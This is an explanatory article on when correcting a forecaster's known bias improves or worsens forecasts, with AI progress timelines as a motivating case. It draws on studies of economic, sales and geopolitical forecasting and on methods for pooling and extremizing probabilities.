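# When correcting a known bias makes forecasts of AI risk better or worse

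## What correcting a forecast means, and when it should help

Correcting a forecast means changing it to offset past errors that ran in the same direction. Economists and sales planners have studied such corrections for decades. People who forecast the progress and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether to correct their own forecasts, because many of them have been wrong in the same direction several times in a row.

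Suppose a forecaster gave dates for four AI milestones, and AI systems reached all four one to four years before she expected. She now has to give a date for a fifth. She could keep her method, move the new date earlier by her average past miss, or move it earlier by part of that average. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly reviewed forecasts he had published in March 2025 of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He had underestimated the pace of progress, as had most other people, including AI researchers and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments).

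What she should do depends on how much of her record is bias and how much is noise. Bias is the average error of a set of forecasts in one direction, such as dates that are on average too late. Noise is scatter with no consistent direction. Four late dates in a row suggest bias, but an unbiased forecaster whose errors are independent and equally likely to be early or late would produce them one time in sixteen. If she shifts the fifth date by more than her actual bias, she overcorrects, and her error changes sign or grows.

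The error in a forecast date is a number of years. Probabilities need other measures, because an event forecast at 70% either happens or does not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Corrections to probabilities often use the log-odds scale, where no shift can push a probability below 0 or above 1.

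### Changing the judge, the number or the next forecast

Debiasing consists of training and procedures meant to stop a forecaster from making the biased judgment in the first place. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe it as difficult and often impractical, though sometimes successful.

Recalibration leaves the forecaster as she is. Someone who uses her probabilities, or an analyst in between, puts them through a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The standard version that Han and Budescu set out turns a stated probability p into

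p′ = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

which amounts to raising the odds to the power γ and then multiplying them by δ. With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. With γ = 0.5 it becomes 60%. The parameter δ moves every forecast the same way, so it suits a forecaster who gives events too much or too little probability across the board, while γ suits one who is too timid or too bold. Values of γ above 1 move a probability away from 50%, and forecasters call this extremizing when they do it to pooled probabilities. The data do not always favour it. Han and Budescu looked for the γ that would have given each forecast in a survey by the European Central Bank its best score, and the median was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment, which means pulling more than half of those forecasts inward.

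The forecaster with the four late dates is considering a simpler correction: shifting her forecast by her own average past error. She needs only a record of her past errors, without any training or a fitted curve. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, recounts that early work on bias in economic forecasts led to advice to use the same method.

### What people forecast about AI

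Some forecasts concern a measure of AI capability at a fixed date. A common measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert five hours. Forecasts of this kind can be checked quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found within weeks that her January median for the end of the year, 24 hours, already looked too low.

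The score is noisy, though. Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. So a forecaster who was too low by a factor of two on short tasks can't assume she will be off by the same factor on long ones.

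Other forecasts, called AI timelines, estimate when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually as a probability distribution. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) put the likely arrival of an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Arrival dates produce a lopsided record. If a forecaster says 2035 and the milestone comes in 2030, she learns at once that her date was five years too late, but if it comes in 2040, she won't know the size of her error until then. A record of only the milestones already reached therefore contains too many forecasts that were too late, and its average overstates how late her forecasts tend to be. She gets a fairer estimate by also counting the milestones she expected by now that have not arrived, or by scoring forecasts for a fixed year.

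Forecasts of catastrophe, such as the probability that AI causes human extinction this century, have no outcomes to be scored against yet, so nobody can compute their average past error.

### When subtracting the past error helps

Write each of her errors as the forecast date minus the actual date, in years, so that a late date gives a positive number. Suppose every error is the sum of a fixed bias b and a random part with mean zero and variance s², and that the random parts are independent. If she leaves the next forecast alone, its expected squared error is

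b² + s².

Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works through this split into squared bias plus variance step by step. Squaring the errors makes one miss of six years count as much as nine misses of two years, which suits decisions where large errors cause most of the harm. The Brier score also squares errors.

Now let her subtract the average of her n past errors. That average equals b plus the average of n random parts, and the variance of the second piece is s²/n. Subtracting it removes b from the forecast, but brings in the noise with which she measured b. The expected squared error becomes

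s² + s²/n.

Both expressions contain s², so it cancels when we compare them. The correction lowers the expected squared error only if b² is greater than s²/n, which means the bias must be larger than the typical error in her estimate of it.

She can also subtract a share k of the average. Then (1 − k)b of the bias remains, and k times the measurement noise enters, for a total of

(1 − k)²b² + s² + k²s²/n.

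Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best share:

k = b² / (b² + s²/n).

Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, derive the same expression to decide how much of a predicted change in temperature or rainfall to believe. They also get the same k when they score a whole probability distribution by its expected log likelihood. This result matters here because AI timelines are usually distributions.

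Suppose her true bias is 2 years and the random part of her error has a standard deviation of 3 years. If her forecast is not corrected, its expected squared error is 2² + 3² = 13.

| Past errors | Full correction | Best share to remove | Expected squared error at best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | 31% | 11.77 |
| 2 | 13.50 | 47% | 11.12 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 57% | 10.71 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 64% | 10.44 |
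| 10 | 9.90 | 82% | 9.73 |

With a single past error, full correction raises the expected squared error from 13 to 18, even though the bias is real and she is moving the date in the right direction on average. With two past errors, full correction still does slight harm. With three or more it helps, and with four it lowers the expected squared error to 11.25. The best partial correction does better in every row. However many past errors she has, the expected squared error can't fall below 9, because the noise in the new forecast remains.

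A forecaster doesn't need to find the exact best share, because removing any positive share less than twice the best one beats leaving the forecast alone. Removing half of the measured bias gives an expected squared error of 12.25 with one past error and 10.56 with four, an improvement in both cases. She should also widen her distribution a little, because she is unsure of the size of the correction as well as of the milestone. With four past errors and the 64% correction, she should report a variance of 10.44 instead of 9.

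The forecaster doesn't know b and s, which she needs to calculate the best share. Rasmusen calls an estimator that uses the best share an "oracle", because only an oracle could supply the true values. She could use her average past error in place of b. Jewson and Hawkins do the equivalent for their climate forecasts and warn that the formula then loses some of its optimality. The square of her average past error also has an expected value of b² + s²/n, which is always more than b². With one past error, that is 13 instead of 4, and a forecaster who put 13 into the formula would remove 59% of the measured bias, nearly double the best share. People with short records will therefore tend to correct too much even when they use the formula for partial correction. Jewson and Hawkins add, as a rule of thumb, that the method is more likely to help when k comes out near one half than when it comes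 out close to 0 or 1.

### Three ways the condition fails

The algebra assumes independent errors, a stable bias and a raw forecast. AI forecasters often have none of these.

Her four dates may all have been late for the same reason, such as overlooking a new training method that sped up progress on every milestone, in which case she has something closer to one past error than to four. If the random parts of her errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 5.6 instead of 2.25. Full correction then gives an expected squared error of 14.6, and she would do better to leave the forecast alone. As the correlation approaches 1, the expected squared error approaches the 18 in the top row of the table. Jewson and Hawkins faced the same problem with 15 climate models that share parts of their design. For UK temperature, the share of the predicted change worth keeping was between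 0.8 and 1.0 for most of the century if the models were independent, and between 0.5 and 0.8 if their correlation was 0.75.

She needs to work out whether the shared cause will affect the fifth date too. If the new method is still speeding things up and she still leaves it out of her forecasts, the cause is part of her bias and she should correct for it. If its effect has ended, or she has since included it in her forecasts, it was noise that happened to affect four dates. The same caution applies to surveys of many forecasters. Todd's comparison covers several groups of people but only one 18-month period, so treating each person's miss as a separate observation would make n look far larger than it is.

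The bias may also have changed since she measured it. If it has vanished, an uncorrected forecast has an expected squared error of 9. Full correction raises that to 15.25 by adding the square of the old bias, 4, and the measurement noise, 2.25. With a long record and negligible measurement noise, full correction reduces the expected squared error only if more than half of the old bias remains.

Croushore tested a bias correction on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For each quarter from 1980 to 2018, he shifted the latest forecast by the average error of recent years. The typical error (the root mean square) of the corrected forecasts was 12% larger than the survey's when he measured the bias over five years, and more than 21% larger when he measured it over ten. When he halved the correction, the error was 1% smaller than the survey's for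 the five-year version and 7% larger for the ten-year version. None of these differences was statistically significant, so it is less certain that the correction did harm than that it failed to help. Over the whole period since 1971, the survey had almost no average error, because runs of forecasts that were too low offset runs that were too high. Croushore's explanation is that forecasters miss a change in the economy for a while, then understand it and fix their methods, after which a correction based on the bad years makes a sound forecast less accurate. Findings of bias have also shifted over time, and *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions* (2012) traces how results from early tests reversed as more years of data came in.

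Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, ran a similar exercise on more variables, using at each date only the data then available. Correcting for average past error made forecasts worse for 11 of 12 macroeconomic series. For one measure of inflation, the squared error rose by 42%. But correction improved the forecasts of all eight interest rates and yields they tested, and cut the squared error for the ten-year Treasury yield by about 30%. Rates had been falling for decades, and forecasters kept expecting them to fall less than they did. This is the best argument for correcting AI forecasts, since a forecaster who has underestimated a long trend year after year may well be in the same position. However, the argument holds only if her errors come from such a trend, and she can't establish that from a few predicted dates that turned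 out to be too late.

The remaining failure is correcting a forecast that someone has already corrected. Suppose that she notices her record and moves her fifth date two years earlier, which is exactly right. A reader who knows her record, but not that she has acted on it, takes off another two years. The expected squared error is back at 13, as it was before any correction, but the date is now too early. This can easily happen with published AI forecasts, because the forecaster, whoever compiles a survey or summary, and the reader may each adjust for a well-known tendency without saying so. Forecasters may also respond to a correction that they expect. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, warn that company forecasters whose numbers are automatically corrected may distort their inputs to offset the correction in advance.

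### Adjustments to company sales forecasts

That warning comes from the working-paper version of one of the largest field studies of people adjusting forecasts. The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software first forecast demand for each product. Planners then met, looked at promotions, weather, stock levels and recent errors, and raised or lowered the forecast if they saw reason to. They were partly correcting software they did not trust and partly responding to news that the software lacked. A forecaster who changes an AI timeline usually has both motives too.

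In the 2006 paper's data on three manufacturers and a retailer, the adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

| Companies and direction | Mean error of software forecast | Mean error after adjustment | Adjustments in the wrong direction |
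|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

At the manufacturers, the median error also fell after upward adjustments, from 20.2% to 17.6%. The typical upward adjustment therefore helped slightly, but a minority of very bad ones raised the average error. At the retailer, the median error doubled, from 21.2% to 43.2%. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused the demand forecast with a decision about how much to stock, so some of the recorded error did not come from misjudging demand. This confusion probably explains much of the bias there.

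Optimism is the likely reason for the difference between upward and downward adjustments. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, mentions wishful thinking as a possible cause. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews earlier studies of a UK healthcare company where adjustments improved accuracy overall but added an optimistic bias. Small upward adjustments also did badly at that company.

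In the 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues also tested partial correction by halving every adjustment in later data that they had kept out of their analysis. For upward adjustments, this lowered the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. For downward adjustments, it raised the mean error from 29.8% to 49.3% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.8% at the retailer, because planners who lowered a forecast had usually not lowered it enough. Cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments did not help, even though small adjustments had seemed less useful, because many of the small downward ones were in the right direction but did not go far enough.

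A formula fitted separately to upward and downward adjustments did better. It cut the retailer's mean error to 27.4% for upward adjustments and 18.9% for downward ones. At the manufacturers, it barely changed the results for downward adjustments, since the planners there had already given bad news about the right weight. For upward adjustments, the manufacturers' mean error with the formula was 32.9%, almost the same as the 32.3% they would have had by keeping the software's forecast.

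## Training forecasters to avoid bias: the Good Judgment Project

Fildes and colleagues tested formulas that adjusted a forecast after a planner had made it. Debiasing starts earlier, with the forecaster's own judgment. One of its largest tests took place in a series of tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did so much better than the other four groups that IARPA stopped funding them after two years.

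### What the volunteers learned

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the group built into its entry. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to get no training, training in probability, or training in thinking through scenarios. They also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team. In the second year, they dropped scenario training and put the 60 best performers of the first year into five elite teams. Comparisons with these first superforecasters are not randomized, because they were selected for their performance.

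The probability module took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour. Trainees learned to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and check how often the event had happened in it. They also learned to average estimates from several sources, use statistical models where these existed, and check themselves for common biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. In a quiz, they rated how sure they were of each answer and then saw how accurate they had been.

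In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four years. They used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the usual score on a yes-or-no question. The last column shows the gap between the groups, adjusted for question difficulty, divided by the spread among forecasters.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement | Gap in standard deviations |
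|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

These are large gains for an hour of training, and they lasted through tournament years of about nine months. But the figures cover only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, and many of them had returned from earlier years. Among new recruits, the gain was 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, none of them statistically significant on its own. Returning forecasters gained 13% in the second year and 9% in the third. Perhaps the training needs practice to take effect, or the people it helped were more likely to come back.

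Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often in some years, which could explain part of the gain. For the first two years, Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they controlled for the number of revisions and the date of the first forecast.

It is less clear which lesson improved the forecasts. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes had the best average scores, while advice on political reasoning, added in the third year, made no measurable difference. But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, so its link with better scores is only a correlation.

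Starting from a base rate can also make a forecast worse on a particular question. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. Then a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

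### How much overconfidence was left to correct

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people from the competition's first three years. For each forecast, they took the outcome the forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes occurred. Average confidence was 65.4%, and forecasters were right 63.3% of the time.

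| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered forecasters' confidence, and teamwork mostly raised their accuracy. Trained teams had almost no overconfidence left to correct. Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies, most of them not about forecasting, in which people were overconfident by 9 points on average. Using that figure to take 9 points off every forecast in the tournament would have turned an overconfidence of 2 points into an underconfidence of 7.

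Correcting only the forecasts made with certainty would have helped. Forecasters claimed certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. On yes-or-no questions, treating each "100%" as 84% would lower the standard Brier score of these forecasts from 0.16 to about 0.13. Many of the failures came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened.

A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can also hide a bias. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the chance of change by 10 points. When she says 30%, change happens 20% of the time, so she is underconfident in the status quo, giving it 70% when it holds 80% of the time. When she says 70%, change happens 60% of the time, so she is overconfident. These errors can cancel in the average, making her look well calibrated even though all her forecasts err in the same direction.

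### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that the tournament's forecasters did have a bias of this kind and that training barely reduced it. The paper split the gains from training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters into three parts.

They explain information, bias and noise with a coin example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she has information and says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, so her forecasts still average 25%. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she has a bias and says 36%. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, she adds noise. She still says 50% or 0%, but her answers are unrelated to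 the outcome.

For real questions, Satopää and colleagues suppose that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a number T, and that the event happens if T is above zero. Each forecaster arrives at her own reading of the evidence, R. Both numbers follow normal distributions, and T has a variance of 1. Then

bias = E[R] − E[T],

information = Cov(R, T),

noise = Var(R) − Cov(R, T).

They estimated these quantities from forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, on 87 to 191 questions depending on the comparison. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They then calculated how much each change in bias, information or noise lowered the expected Brier score. The result depends on the order in which the three change, so they averaged over all six orders.

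| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

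The middle columns show the reduction as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. For people working alone, training cut the estimated noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but moved the bias only from 0.46 to 0.45. Teamwork reduced bias more clearly, possibly because the researchers had told the teams to challenge each other's reasoning.

The result surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to remove biases. The result depends partly on what they count as noise. Their model counts overconfidence as noise, because random error in reading the evidence pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Most people would call overconfidence a bias, and the training module warned against it by name. In Moore and colleagues' data, training halved overconfidence for people working alone. Satopää and colleagues also assign everyone in a group the same bias, so if one member always leans high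 and another always leans low, their errors add to the noise. Neglect of base rates also adds to the noise when it makes forecasts too high on some questions and too low on others. A good part of the "noise" that training removed may therefore have been errors whose causes a teacher could point out.

The result still matters for anyone who wants to correct someone else's forecast. She can subtract an error only if she knows its direction, and the errors that training removed had no common direction across people and questions. A forecaster who learns to look up a base rate can fix these errors one question at a time. Averaging many forecasts removes much of the same error, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training therefore probably adds less when someone will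 average the forecasts anyway. The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters and averaged their forecasts, and its best algorithm also moved the pooled probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

The bias that remained after training was large. Change happened on about 19% of the questions, and by the model's estimates a bias of 0.45 alone would raise the average forecast of change to 33%. Because the bias was always in the same direction, an analyst could have reduced it by lowering every forecast of change, but she would have needed to know whose forecasts they were. Superforecasters had an estimated bias of −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Applying the correction for ordinary trained forecasters to them would have moved their bias to −0.54, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.45 it was meant to remove.

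Superforecasters sometimes overcorrected on their own. About ten days before questions closed, their average forecast of change fell below the true rate, and for a while they were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were competing for rank. A forecaster who says 0% instead of 5% gains a little on nearly every question but loses heavily on the rare one where the event happens, so someone who mainly wants to come first may take the risk.

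### Arguing against oneself

Psychologists often recommend the simpler exercise of thinking of reasons why things could have turned out differently. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested it on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. Their students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told some of them that the British had won and an equal number that the Gurkhas had. They then asked these students for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

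In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the reported result would have seemed to them if nobody had told them about it.

| Group | Students | Average probability of the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the result | 19 | 48.3% |
| Told, no thoughts listed | 20 | 58.2% |
| Told, asked for two thoughts | 19 | 54.3% |
| Told, asked for ten thoughts | 21 | 68.0% |

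Knowing the result raised the estimate by 10 points. Asking for two counterarguments lowered it by 4 points, which was not a significant change. Asking for ten instead raised it by another 10 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which doubled the bias. The first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Students asked for two thoughts gave the reported result a 55% chance, and those asked for ten gave it a 76% chance.

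Sanna and colleagues explain this by how hard the task felt. Students who struggled to think of ten ways the other side could have won concluded that there weren't many. On a seven-point scale, the median difficulty rating was 6 for students listing ten thoughts and 3 for those listing two, and students who found the task harder gave the reported result a higher probability. Later studies support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people who listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently became more biased, unless they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while considering other outcomes made the known outcome seem more likely.

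All of these people were judging events that had already happened, and forecasters might react differently. The tournament offers some evidence that they do. Scenario training encouraged volunteers to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions, and it made them more accurate than volunteers who had no training. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues found that it helped less than probability training, while Chang and colleagues found that the two helped about equally. Considering alternatives did not backfire in this form, perhaps because nobody had to list ten of them.

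### A structured technique for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long had their own debiasing methods. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that US and UK government handbooks recommend the method, although researchers have rarely tested it.

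Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique. They gave a probability task to two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had just learned the technique and used it, while the other had not learned it and did not have to follow any particular method. The analysts who used the technique were no more accurate than the others. One likely reason is that the technique makes little use of base rates. Dhami and colleagues point out that when some explanations are much more likely than others at the start, its results depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The volunteers in the tournament had learned to start with base rates.

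Processing the analysts' answers statistically did improve accuracy. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, so that those for mutually exclusive explanations covering every possibility add up to 100%. They then combined the answers of several analysts. Neither step requires a record of past errors or requires the analyst to notice a bias. Mandel (2019) has since urged intelligence agencies to look closely at such methods, which they can apply after an analyst finishes her work.

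## Making pooled probabilities more extreme

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm moved pooled probabilities closer to 0 or 1 to correct a bias that averaging creates. A group can have this bias even if every member is perfectly calibrated. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace it to random error near the ends of the probability scale and to each forecaster having only part of the evidence.

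When the right probability is close to 0% or 100%, a forecast can miss by more toward the middle of the scale than toward the end. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster overstates the odds by a factor of five and says 99%, while another understates them by the same factor and says 79%. Their errors cancel on the log-odds scale, but the average of their probabilities is 89%. The median of a large group avoids this problem, and Baron and colleagues say the average of the log odds arguably does too.

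Partial evidence affects all three kinds of average. A forecaster who knows she has seen only some of the evidence sensibly avoids forecasts near 0% or 100%. If everyone does this and each has seen different evidence, the group has more evidence than its average forecast reflects. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is always too close to the base rate unless the forecasts are identical.

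The proof assumes that forecasters are calibrated. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so averaging their forecasts may make the pooled probability about right, and extremizing would then undo the improvement.

### How far the evidence justifies going

The usual formula starts from the geometric mean of the odds. For n forecasters, multiply their odds together and take the nth root, which is the same as averaging their log odds. Then raise the result to a power a:

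pooled odds = [(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)]^a.

The power a does the same job as γ in the recalibration formula, so values above 1 extremize the pool.

Suppose three people start at even odds on an event, and each arrives at a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. If they have read the same report, the pool should stay at 70%, so a = 1. If each has independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the pooled odds should be 12.7 to 1, or 93%, which corresponds to a = 3. Any average of the three forecasts would still be 70%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows more generally that when forecasters use different information accurately, a pool that always stays between the lowest and highest forecast fails to use some of that information.

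"Independent" has a strict meaning here. Among cases with the same outcome, knowing one forecaster's evidence must not help predict another's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which forecasters see different evidence that is not independent in this sense. A coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two people each see one past toss land heads, and each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, which corresponds to an *a* of about 1.6. Multiplying their odds, as if *a* were 2, gives 4/5, which is too high because both tosses are evidence about the same unknown bias of the coin.

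Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show how the best amount of extremizing depends on the overlap between forecasters' information. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, find that the best pooled probability can be less extreme than the average when forecasters share enough information. They expect overlap to be common because experts often have similar training and use similar models.

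Making a pooled probability slightly more extreme is still reasonable when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for calibrated forecasters who hold different amounts of information, a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to worsen it. The proof does not cover large adjustments, such as squaring the odds.

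### What the correction did to real forecasts

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) ran one of the main tests of the formula in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, with forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. The extremized pool was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the median, so extremizing accounts for only part of the gain.

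Without a parameter like δ, this formula can't correct the forecasts of a group that overestimates how likely events are to happen. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a project that collected forecasts through a public website, used the formula with both γ and δ. Its data covered 176 questions and 1,401 volunteers. Researchers fitted the formula to 90% of the questions, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question.

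| Method | Brier score | Improvement over the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with separate parameters for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Fitting separate parameters for each person added little. The version that recalibrated everyone in the same way and averaged the log odds beat the simple average on 86% of the questions.

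These gains are large, but they came with a correction that mostly lowered the forecasts rather than extremizing them. In the version with a 26.7% gain, γ was about 1.16 and δ about 0.50, so the formula roughly halved everyone's odds and made them only slightly more extreme. It turned a forecast of 50% into 33% and one of 80% into 71%. All the questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and usually it did not. The same parameters would make forecasts worse on questions about whether the status quo will last.

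Individual forecasters can also be too cautious, and the formula then helps even before their forecasts are pooled. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, but on average they were underconfident by 7.6 points. Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 and got the best calibration with 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. The Brier score components they report imply that the correction would lower the score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

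They chose 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new forecasts. The value is also specific to those analysts. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes take as a sign of professional caution. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's tournament were slightly overconfident, and applying 2.2 to their individual forecasts would have made that worse. If the analysts read the study and became bolder, 2.2 would be too high for them as well.

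### The dispute over Metaculus forecasts

The main weakness of this evidence is that *a*, the amount of extremizing, was chosen after the outcomes were known. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar say extremizing has historically been ad hoc, and warn that fitting the amount to past data can cause overfitting, where a formula matches accidents of the data that will not recur. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, argued over whether this had happened there.

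A forum user called Simon M compared ways of pooling the forecasts on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. Extremizing with a = 2.5 lowered the Brier score from 0.117 to 0.116 but raised the log score from 0.371 to 0.387. Lower is better on both scores. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who had recommended the geometric mean of the odds but hesitated to recommend extremizing it, then tried a = 1.5, which did better than the other methods.

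Simon M replied that, in hindsight, one can always find a value that improves the forecasts unless they are already perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasters were underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% since then, so a value fitted to the whole record would overcorrect new forecasts. He also tried a fairer test, fitting the value to the latest 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost the same as without extremizing. Metaculus users can see the community's forecast before making their own, so their forecasts share information that extremizing would count more than once.

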